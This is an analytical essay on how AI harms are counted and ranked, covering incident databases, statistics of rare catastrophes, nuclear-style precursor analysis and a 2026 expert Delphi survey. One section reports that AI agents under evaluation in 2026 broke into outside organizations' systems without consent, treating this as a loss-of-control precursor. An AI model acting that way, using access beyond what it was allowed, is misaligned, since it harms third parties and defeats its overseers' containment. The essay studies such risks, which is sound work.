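Most defenders of the precautionary principle want some evidence that a threat is realistic before anyone acts on it. The most direct evidence is harm that has already happened, and researchers have been collecting public reports of harm from AI for several years. They have recorded many deepfake scams and robotaxi crashes but no catastrophe on the scale that Saeri and colleagues asked about. How reassuring this is depends on how researchers compile the counts and on how much a few years without a catastrophe can show about how likely one is.

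### How a count is made

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is public and run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors must identify a specific event and ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A fairly small harm, such as a court filing that a lawyer had to correct, may qualify, but a chatbot outage usually doesn't, even if it affects thousands of users.

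Editors count an event as a "near harm" if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard then worked as designed. They also normally exclude forecasts, errors that stay inside a test and security flaws that nobody has exploited.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models instead of human editors to find AI incidents in news stories. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. A third model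 writes a summary and rates the severity. The OECD does not independently check the stories.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can count a prediction as a hazard. In early December 2026, it included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) would normally exclude such a warning. In July 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

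The AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1828, which slightly overstates the total if editors have merged duplicates. The OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December, more than ten times as many. Its total had grown by roughly 28 a day since 10 November, when it was about 18,935.

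### The leading categories

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by an editor of the AI Incident Database, sorts the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Type of harm | New incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
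| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government power and civil rights | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

This table partly reflects what the editors had time to research, so it is not a reliable ranking of how often each harm occurs. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and searched for earlier cases. Without those fourteen, political influence would fall from second place to a tie for sixth. Many older events also entered the database during these months.

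Incident counts can miss frequent harms as well as rare ones. Only one of the 148 incidents appears to concern the screening of job applicants, and it involves software that allegedly scored them in secret. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were turned down, so they have little to report. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to count a statistical disparity as an incident unless the source identifies particular events, so the résumé-screening experiment would add no incidents. A social scientist who wants to know how common hiring discrimination is would do better to run such an experiment than to consult a database.

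Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare harms, because each incident adds one to the total regardless of its severity. One entry in the AIID covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Another covers scammers who tried to fool a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy.

Rating severity could correct for this, but people disagree about the ratings. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) proposes separate terms for incidents, serious incidents and disasters. In a small test described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched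 the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each other. That makes the models useful for processing many reports, but the reviewers' initial agreement is a low standard for deciding which harm is worse.

### The missing denominator

We turn a count into a rate by dividing it by how often the harm could have occurred. Airlines can do this. According to the AI Incident Database, which uses aviation as a model, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of crashes alone would show much less of this progress, because people now fly far more.

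Most uses of AI have no such denominator. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AI incidents in the AIID rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. In an invented example, if incidents rose from 100 to 150 while uses rose from 10 million to 30 million, incidents per million uses would fall from 10 to 5. If uses rose by only 10 percent, the rate would rise. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share is a poor measure of safety, since a wave of stories on AI company profits would also lower it.

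Incident counts also depend on who reports. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language news are probably overrepresented. Harms inside private organizations or in the routine work of a government office may never become public. A low count for a country could mean that its AI is safe or that its journalists are not free to report the harm it causes.

### What counts are good for

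A reader who doubts an entry in the AIID can open the attached reports to check who made the allegation and what evidence they gave, which isn't possible for an estimate that extinction has a 10 percent probability. The entries also name the groups affected, which makes it hard for a funder to dismiss AI harm as mostly hypothetical. The list for May to July includes schoolgirls whose classmates made fake sexual images of them, people wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match, and older people who lost their savings to scammers using a cloned voice or face.

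Counts can also reveal harms that few people would have thought to ask about. A panel of experts might not have listed scams that use fake photographs of lost pets, but two from Florida appear in the same three months. Once several lawyers have filed briefs with invented citations, a court can start checking citations without knowing the worldwide rate. Incident counting is probably the most useful method for hazards like these, because similar failures recur and people can learn from them.

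### Ten years without a catastrophe

The same method is much weaker when the count is zero. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability every year, independent of earlier years. If that probability is 26 percent, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.26)^10, or about 5 percent. Ten years without one therefore let us reject only yearly probabilities above about 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

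The rule of three, a shortcut statisticians use, puts the upper limit on an event's probability at roughly 3/n after n trials without the event. If each year is a trial, the limit is 30 percent after ten years, which is a little too high, and 3 percent after a hundred years, which is much more accurate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without an event. The limit is the highest probability that fits the record reasonably well. It is not an estimate of the true probability, since zero fits the record too.

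The space shuttle, for example, flew 24 successful missions before *Challenger* exploded on the 25th. At the 95 percent level, those successes were consistent with a failure rate as high as 12 percent per flight, so they could not settle whether the rate was 1 in 100,000, as NASA's managers said, or 1 in 100, as the engineers said. Even at the engineers' rate, the first 24 flights had a 79 percent chance of all succeeding. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

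A decade without extinction would do little to settle the argument about whether AI will cause it. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance over a decade is right, there is a 90 percent chance that extinction will not happen in that time. Someone who started out thinking that his estimate and a probability near zero were equally plausible would still give his estimate a 47 percent chance of being right ten years later. Nobody would survive to record human extinction, so any count of past cases will be zero, however high the risk was.

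Counting each use of AI separately does not make a year without a catastrophe more informative about the risk per year, however many uses there are. Suppose a billion conversations take place in a year and none of them leads to a pandemic. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a billion on the risk per conversation. With another billion conversations the next year, this limit would still allow an average of three pandemics.

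More trials help when each one is a separate opportunity for the accident, as in aviation. Price estimates that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests one in 10 million as a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. To show by counting that flights are this safe, we would need 30 million flights without an accident, which is about 300 days of worldwide traffic. Counting can't show the same for the first superhuman AI, because it can be launched for the first time only once.

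The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. If AI models improve quickly, ten years of safe use of weaker models may be a poor guide to the risk from stronger ones. Better safeguards, on the other hand, would lower p. The record is therefore even less informative than the 26 percent limit implies.

### When a few events cause most of the loss

Past losses may also mislead us about the average loss. Losses from wars and pandemics are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the total. A single pandemic can kill tens of millions of people, whereas most outbreaks kill very few.

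A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss. The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means more inequality. If a is greater than 1, the largest fraction q of events causes a share of the total equal to

q^(1 − 1/a).

With a = 1.1 and q = 0.01, this is 0.01^0.091, or about 0.66, so the largest 1 percent of events cause about 66 percent of all losses.

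Suppose the smallest loss in the record is $1 million. With the same exponent, half of all events cost less than $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. A record of only 50 events has a 61 percent chance of including none from the largest 1 percent. The mean loss calculated from such a record would be, on average, about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true figure. Some short records would contain a huge event and overstate the mean, but most would understate it.

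A funder who relied on counts of AI incidents would tend to underfund work on rare catastrophes, even if the database were complete and every entry correct. Adding more small incidents, such as puppy scams, would not reduce the error, because nearly all of it comes from events the funder hasn't seen.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With a = 2, the largest 1 percent of events would cause only 10 percent of losses, and the record would be much more reliable. Nobody has established which exponent fits harm from AI, or whether losses from scams and pandemics follow the same distribution. Deaths also cannot exceed the number of people alive. The calculation is a reason not to treat a small average as proof that the hazard is small, but it is not evidence that a very large loss is coming, because an analyst who assumes a heavy tail has already partly assumed that conclusion.

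### Are estimates of catastrophe any better?

Defenders of incident counting can reply that its weaknesses don't make forecasts of catastrophe reliable. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters estimating the probability of extinction from AI have to rely on personal judgment. They have no past cases to study, as an insurer does with millions of drivers, and no tested theory like the one an engineer uses to calculate the load at which a beam will break. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base costly or restrictive policies on such estimates.

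Forecasters' success on ordinary questions reveals little about their skill with very small probabilities. Forecasters often receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who says 1 percent is wrong by a factor of 100, but if the event does not happen, the penalty is only 0.0001. For a hazard that could kill 8 billion people, the same error raises the expected loss from 800,000 deaths to 80 million.

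Price answers with the principle he used against the *Nature* editorial, that a larger possible loss needs less evidence before we take it seriously. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. In both places, people set the standard of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Doctors examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

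Price thinks that dismissing a real danger from AI is the worse mistake, and that anyone who wants to set the concern aside therefore needs a very strong case. He responds to the worry about Pascal's mugging by arguing that we should rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

That reply is less convincing against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they distrust the claimed probabilities. It is stronger if we separate investigating a hazard from acting on it. An emergency room doctor doesn't need to know the probability of a heart attack to order a test, but would want the result before operating. Similarly, a government could, without accepting anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, pay for tests of whether AI models help people make pathogens. Halting all frontier training would need stronger justification,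 because a halt would be much more expensive and could have dangers of its own.

Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about what the estimate is for. Price's argument is a good reason to investigate hazards that have no entries in the databases. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason not to treat a 5 percent guess as if it were as well supported as a 5 percent accident rate. A funder can't use either argument to decide exactly where to rank extinction.

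### Learning from smaller failures

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count usefully. Nuclear regulators partly get around this by studying precursors, smaller failures that complete part of the path to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a program for this since 1979. Its analysts start with something that went wrong at a plant, such as a power failure. They then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability, given that failure, that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. They call an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

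Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power. In this invented example, it has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and a pump that can cool the core without them but has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the probability rises to 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Neither event damaged the core, but damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

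Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the risk. If there is also a 1 in 500 chance that bad fuel stops both generators at once, the first probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Analysts therefore look for causes that could disable several safeguards together.

Precursors can make a short record much more informative. Suppose regulators observe ten precursors over 1,000 reactor-years (for example, 100 reactors operating for ten years), each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If no such accident occurred, counting accidents alone would give an estimate of zero, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The precursor estimate is 300 times lower than this limit, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy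 of the plant model.

Ignoring precursors can lead to disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and stopped the leak. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where operators took more than two hours to notice, and part of the core melted. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had also found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights that landed safely. Price recalls that six months before the launch they warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The damaged seals were better evidence about the danger than the safe landings, which had been counted as successes.

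### The AI agent incidents of 2026

During evaluations by developers or testing firms in 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, entered the computer systems of outside organizations several times. These organizations had not agreed to take part. According to an entry added to the AI Incident Database in November, agents in a safety test also tried to exploit weaknesses in an outside research organization's website.

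These incidents show that an agent can cross a boundary its testers thought was secure or had failed to make clear. They make it much harder to dismiss the first step in a loss-of-control scenario as speculative. Developers can also repair the specific weakness an incident exposes, such as an internet connection that should have been closed, and have reason to check for it elsewhere.

Counts of AI incidents do not give the probability of a catastrophe. To calculate it as a nuclear analyst would, we would need to know how likely an agent is to move from an ordinary outside system to one that could cause mass harm, how likely it is to then cause that harm, and how likely people are to fail to stop it. If someone put these probabilities at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in a million per incident. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the result could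 be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on these steps.

We also don't know how often agents cross such boundaries. Three break-ins in 300 tests would be far more alarming than three in 3 million, which would suggest that the safeguards usually work. Testers may have given an agent hacking tools, turned off its normal safeguards or asked it to attack a practice target, so it could behave differently from a product in ordinary use. A developer that tests more thoroughly and publishes its failures will have more recorded incidents than a secretive competitor, so using these counts to score safety would make the more careful company look worse.

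The rules for counting incidents make precursor analysis harder. If an automatic safeguard stops an agent from escaping a test, editors of the AI Incident Database would usually not record a near harm. A nuclear analyst would want to know about the event because it shows how many safeguards were left. In an older set of 100 classified incidents from the database, 15 were near misses, 41 caused harm, and the rest were unclear. Public reports will probably always favor failures that hurt someone outside the company, so precursor analysis would also need developers to share records of successful safeguards, either voluntarily or by law.

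In the debate about extinction from AI, someone worried about loss of control may see incidents involving AI agents as the first steps toward disaster, while a skeptic may see the same incidents as ordinary security failures that people found and fixed. The incidents should make both more confident that containment can fail, but they will still disagree about the later steps until someone tests those steps separately.

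### Can frequent harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether frequent harms and catastrophe are separate hazards, as the discussion so far has treated them. A "decisive" catastrophe is sudden, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. An "accumulative" one builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock that the society could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

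Frequent harms such as scams could add up to an existential catastrophe only if they destroyed something that helps people recover from other dangers, such as trust in elections or in emergency warnings. Large total losses would not be enough. For example, if years of fake videos led half the population to dismiss a government's stay-at-home broadcast as a deepfake during a pandemic, the pandemic could become much deadlier.

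Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a related argument about AI that already exists. They use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. The paper suggests that AI could also be a risk factor, even without human-level intelligence, by encouraging an arms race between states, strengthening surveillance or damaging the flow of reliable information.

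Even a small effect on the risk of catastrophe could matter in an expected-value ranking. Shulman and Thornley used a 5 percent risk of nuclear catastrophe over a century, with at least 5 billion deaths. If AI-made propaganda raised that risk from 5 to 5.05 percent, the expected loss would grow by at least 0.0005 × 5 billion = 2.5 million deaths, or 25,000 a year. Hardly any of the political videos in the AIID kill anyone directly, so a simple count of deaths would miss almost all of this expected loss.

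However, the one-hundredth figure is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis and do not try to calculate the net effect, which would have to include ways that AI reduces existential risk. Societies also adapt. People who have seen many fake videos may become harder to fool, or they may stop believing genuine ones, and a rising count of deepfakes is consistent with both.

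To find out, researchers would have to track what the smaller harms are supposed to weaken, such as people's willingness to follow genuine emergency warnings. They could measure whether exposure to deepfakes changes that willingness. If it does, a researcher who wants to keep a pandemic from becoming a catastrophe might have good reason to work on deepfaked election videos, which most lists would count as an everyday harm.

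## Can people who agree on the estimates still rank hazards differently?

Experts who accept the same figures for how often each hazard kills and how many people die each time can still rank the hazards differently, because they have to decide how to combine the two figures. Each ranking method does this differently, and the differences can be large.

In this invented example, everyone in a group accepts the same figures for three hazards. Hazard A is medical software that miscalculates drug doses, causing 100 accidents a year that kill 2 people each. Hazard B is an AI system that runs a chemical plant near a city, with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a leak that kills 5,000 people. Hazard C is a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. It has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 1 billion people.

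### Three methods, three orders

Ranking by expected value means multiplying each hazard's frequency by its death toll. The medical software kills an average of 200 people a year, the chemical plant 50 and the pandemic 1,000, so the pandemic ranks first, the software second and the plant third.

Incident counting ranks hazards only by frequency, so the order is A, B, C. A real database would probably not separate B from C. After ten years it would hold about 1,000 accidents with medical software, and there is a 90 percent chance it would hold neither a chemical leak nor a pandemic.

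For a catastrophe-averse ranking, we can use the F-N limit with a = 2 that passes through HSE's point of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. This sets the limit for an accident with N deaths at 0.5/N² a year. For an accident that kills 2 people, the limit is 0.125 a year, and the medical accidents happen 100 times a year, which is 800 times the limit. For a leak that kills 5,000 people, the limit is once in 50 million years, and the plant's rate is 500,000 times that. The pandemic's rate is 2 trillion times its limit, so the order is C, B, A.

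| Measure | A: medical software | B: chemical plant | C: pandemic | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | A, B, C |
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 50 | 1,000 | C, A, B |
| Times over the F-N limit, a = 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | C, A, B |
| Times over the F-N limit, a = 2 | 800 | 500,000 | 2 trillion | C, B, A |

With a = 1, the limit is 0.01/N, so dividing a hazard's likelihood by the limit always gives 100 times its expected deaths. Hazards therefore rank in the same order as under expected value.

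Engineers normally use such limits to decide whether something passes or fails, not to rank the failures. The online essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* gives the example of American nuclear regulators, whose benchmark for reactor core damage is less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. All three hazards here fail, and ranking them by how badly they fail goes beyond the method's usual purpose.

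Whether a hazard fails can also depend on where an inspector draws its boundaries. If the 100 medical accidents are spread evenly over 1,000 hospitals, each hospital has 0.1 accidents a year, which is below the limit of 0.125. Every hospital would pass, even though the accidents would still kill a total of 200 people a year.

### One formula for all three methods

All three methods order hazards by the same expression,

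f × N^a,

where f is the yearly frequency of an event, N is the number of deaths and a is the exponent from the F-N limit. If a = 0, the death toll drops out and only the frequency counts, which is incident counting. If a = 1, the result is the expected number of deaths. If a = 2, it is the catastrophe-averse ranking above. The point that anchors the F-N limit makes no difference to the order, because a stricter anchor raises all three scores by the same factor.

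When the exponent a is below about 0.75, these hazards rank in the order medical software (A), chemical plant (B), pandemic (C). At about 0.75 the pandemic overtakes the plant, and at about 0.92 it also overtakes the medical software. At about 1.18 the plant overtakes the medical software too, and the order becomes C, B, A.

An engineer can reach that last ranking with a weaker weighting than the Dutch guideline's. With a = 1.2, each death in an accident ten times as large counts only about 1.6 times as much, which is enough to rank the plant above software that kills four times as many people in an average year.

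Some forms of risk aversion do not fit the formula. The Dutch flood committee's proposal, which adds three times the standard deviation to the expected deaths, gives about 260 for the medical software (if its accidents are independent), 1,540 for the plant and 3 million for the pandemic. This ranks the pandemic first, then the plant, then the medical software, as a = 2 does. Buchak's theory with r(q) = q² roughly doubles the weight of the two rare hazards, to about 100 deaths for the plant and 2,000 for the pandemic, and leaves the medical software near 200. The medical software then ranks above the plant, as it does under expected value. So two people could agree on every estimate, both describe themselves as risk-averse, and still disagree about whether the plant or the medical software ranks higher.

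### Changing only the pandemic's probability

If the pandemic's yearly probability were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million, its expected loss would fall from 1,000 deaths a year to 10, and it would rank last by expected value. The order would then be A, B, C, the same as under incident counting. With a = 2, the pandemic would still exceed its limit by a factor of 20 billion and rank first.

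| Yearly probability of the pandemic | Order by expected value | Order with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 5 million | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| 1 in 20 million to 1 in 5 million | A, C, B | C, B, A |
| 1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 20 million | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| 1 in 2,500 trillion to 1 in 4 trillion | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Below 1 in 2,500 trillion | A, B, C | B, A, C |

If the pandemic's probability is between 1 in 4 trillion and 1 in 20 million, expected value ranks it last and the rule with a = 2 ranks it first. The top of this range is 200,000 times the bottom. If an economist and an engineer both have estimates inside the range, they disagree because they use different rules, and more studies of the probability won't resolve that unless one moves either estimate out of the range.

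Two people who both rank by expected value can also disagree, but only because their estimates differ. Someone who believes the pandemic has a probability of 1 in a million ranks it first, while someone who believes the probability is 1 in 100 million ranks it last. Better evidence about the probability could settle their disagreement.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the rule with a = 2 for hazards this large. At a probability just above 1 in 4 trillion, the pandemic would kill one person every 4,000 years on average. The rule would still rank the pandemic above medical software that kills 200 people every year, and few engineers would defend that ranking. A smaller exponent gives less extreme results, but whoever picks it has to explain why a death in a large accident should count 1.6 times as much rather than twice or ten times as much.

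### The Delphi study of 2026

Experts rarely agree on the estimates, but a single panel's answers can still produce several rankings of the same hazards. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in repeated anonymous rounds, in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers and read other experts' reasons, and they could then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and a second round lets people who misread a definition correct their answers.

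For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

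There are at least three ways to turn these answers into a ranking. The first is mean severity, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighted by probability. If an expert gives 20 percent to negligible harm, 30 percent to minor, 30 percent to substantial, 15 percent to severe and 5 percent to catastrophic, the mean is 2.55. The second uses only the probability of catastrophe, and the third counts how many experts named the risk among their top three concerns.

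| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Share naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside the top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | Outside the top five |
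| Governance failure | Outside the top five | About 14% | Outside the top five |

The severity and catastrophe figures are for business as usual. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads by accident, since the study has a separate category for deliberate disinformation. "Misalignment" means that an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones.

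False information ranks fifth by mean severity, but at least six risks have a higher probability of catastrophe. One of them is misalignment, which falls outside the top five by severity. Readers of MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' summary for the public, could easily miss that false information ranks lower by probability of catastrophe, because the summary lists it among the most severe risks.

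The reason is that, on average, the experts expected false information to do more harm than dangerous capabilities if neither led to a catastrophe. Without the catastrophic answers, the mean for false information is (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) ÷ 0.872 = 3.21, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

The exact order of the top five is uncertain. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth by mean severity. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the probability of catastrophe overlap even for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 percent) and false information (8.9 to 18.1 percent). Different people also rated different risks. About 120 experts claimed to know about dangerous capabilities and 71 about false information, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

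The ranking also depends on the scenario. With practical safeguards in place, the estimated probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7 percent, below misalignment at 9 percent and environmental harm at 12 percent. Two funders could therefore accept every number in the study and still rank the risks differently if one expects governments to act and the other expects them to do nothing.

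The list of top concerns is different again. It includes disinformation, chosen by 22.1 percent of the experts, and the loss of a shared sense of reality, chosen by 21.6 percent, neither of which is in the top five by severity. No risk was a top concern for most of the panel, and even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by just over a quarter.

Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth by concern, the largest gap among the risks that Saeri and colleagues discuss. An expert could consistently rate it low on severity and high on concern if, for example, she thinks it will harm millions of people slightly but almost never kill anyone. Comparing both answers among only the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance would help show whether the gap comes from views like hers or from different groups answering the two questions.

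### How a scale from 1 to 5 weighs deaths

On the study's scale, harm that kills 1 to 99 people is "substantial" and scores 3. Harm that kills up to 1 million people is "severe" and scores 4, and anything above 1 million is "catastrophic" and scores 5. These levels are ordinal, so they rank harms without specifying how much worse one level is than the next. Averaging the scores requires specifying those differences, and numbering the levels from 1 to 5 makes them all equal.

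Negligible harm scores 1, substantial harm 3 and a catastrophe 5. Measured from negligible harm, the death of more than a million people therefore counts exactly twice as much as the death of between 1 and 99. Under this scoring, a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe is as bad as a 20 percent chance of an accident that kills a few dozen people. The experts didn't make this strange value judgment, because they only divided their points among the levels.

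In the example with a mean of 2.55, suppose substantial harm kills 10 people, severe harm 10,000 and catastrophic harm 10 million. The 5 percent chance of catastrophe then accounts for 99.7 percent of the expected deaths but contributes only 0.25 points to the mean, or about a tenth of the total.

The effect is large enough to matter for real answers. One expert on the panel gave discrimination by AI a 70 percent chance of substantial harm and a 30 percent chance of severe harm, citing its use in hiring, credit and healthcare. The mean score is 3.3, with no chance of catastrophe. A hypothetical colleague who thinks misaligned AI will either do negligible harm or cause a catastrophe would have to put the probability of catastrophe above 57.5 percent for misalignment to score higher than 3.3.

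The scale gives a similar result for the three invented hazards. The medical software kills about 1,000 people over five years, which is severe harm and scores 4. The chemical plant has a 4.9 percent chance of causing severe harm and otherwise causes none, so its mean score is about 1.15. The pandemic has a 5 in a million chance of being catastrophic, so its mean score is 1.00002. Mean severity therefore ranks the medical software first, the chemical plant second and the pandemic third, the same order as incident counting. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe puts the pandemic first and ties the other two at zero, because neither can kill a million people, either at once or in total over five years. Neither ranking matches the order by expected deaths.

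Three of the five risks at the top of the panel's list also have the three highest probabilities of catastrophe among the risks in the table, so mean severity does not always favour everyday harms. These three ranked so high because the experts put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent within five years. If the experts had thought catastrophe a hundred times less likely, it would have barely affected the risks' mean severity on this scale.

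Changing the scores assigned to the severity levels is a simple way to check how much the ranking depends on them. MIT's *Delphi findings* lets readers switch between mean severity and the share of points that experts gave to catastrophe. A compromise between the two is to keep the scores for the lower levels and raise the score for catastrophe from 5 to 10. Dangerous capabilities then scores 4.57, weapons and cyberattacks 4.54, power centralization 4.37, competitive dynamics 4.32 and false information 4.08. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first place to fourth among these five, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

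All outcomes in the top level get the same score, whatever that score is. A pandemic that kills 2 million people and the extinction of humanity are both rated catastrophic, so an expert who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors cannot express this on the scale.

### Comparing deaths with other harms

The scale also covers nine kinds of harm besides physical injury, including financial loss, discrimination, and damage to privacy or democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap*, experts who expected a risk to cause several kinds of harm had to rate it at the level of the most severe one. A risk that causes severe harm to privacy, democracy and health therefore scores the same as one that causes severe harm to privacy alone.

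The amount of money treated as equivalent to one death also changes from level to level. The substantial level pairs 1 to 99 deaths with a loss of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The top of the severe level pairs 1 million deaths with $10 billion, which is only $10,000 per death. At the bottom of the catastrophic level, the rate is $100,000 per death. An expert who thinks the value of a life is the same in every accident cannot accept all three rates.

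Some of this unevenness comes from a late correction. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but a trial run with six experts showed that some existing damage exceeded this in a single year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the severe level, so a loss of $50 billion now has no level. They acknowledge this gap, and also that a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths on the same level.

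For the same reason, nobody can turn the panel's percentages into expected deaths. Two experts may both have given a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, with one imagining a million deaths and the other a financial crash that killed no one. Multiplying 20 percent by a million deaths would give 200,000 expected deaths, which the second expert never predicted.

People who agree on the facts can rate a harm differently even when they measure it only in deaths. One panelist gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The panelist supposed that this leads to dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, and asked whether to count all of them or to compare them with the deaths expected under the most likely alternative, perhaps an expensive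 blood test that insurance would not cover for many of the same patients. If those patients would have died anyway, counting every death makes the harm severe, while comparing with the alternative makes it almost zero.

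## Can a ranking reveal whether people differ in probabilities or in values?

An expected-value ranking uses only the product of each hazard's probability and its loss. An expert who estimates the expected loss from an AI catastrophe at 1 million lives may think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1 billion lives, or a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100 billion, which would have to include people not yet born. The hazard has the same rank in either case.

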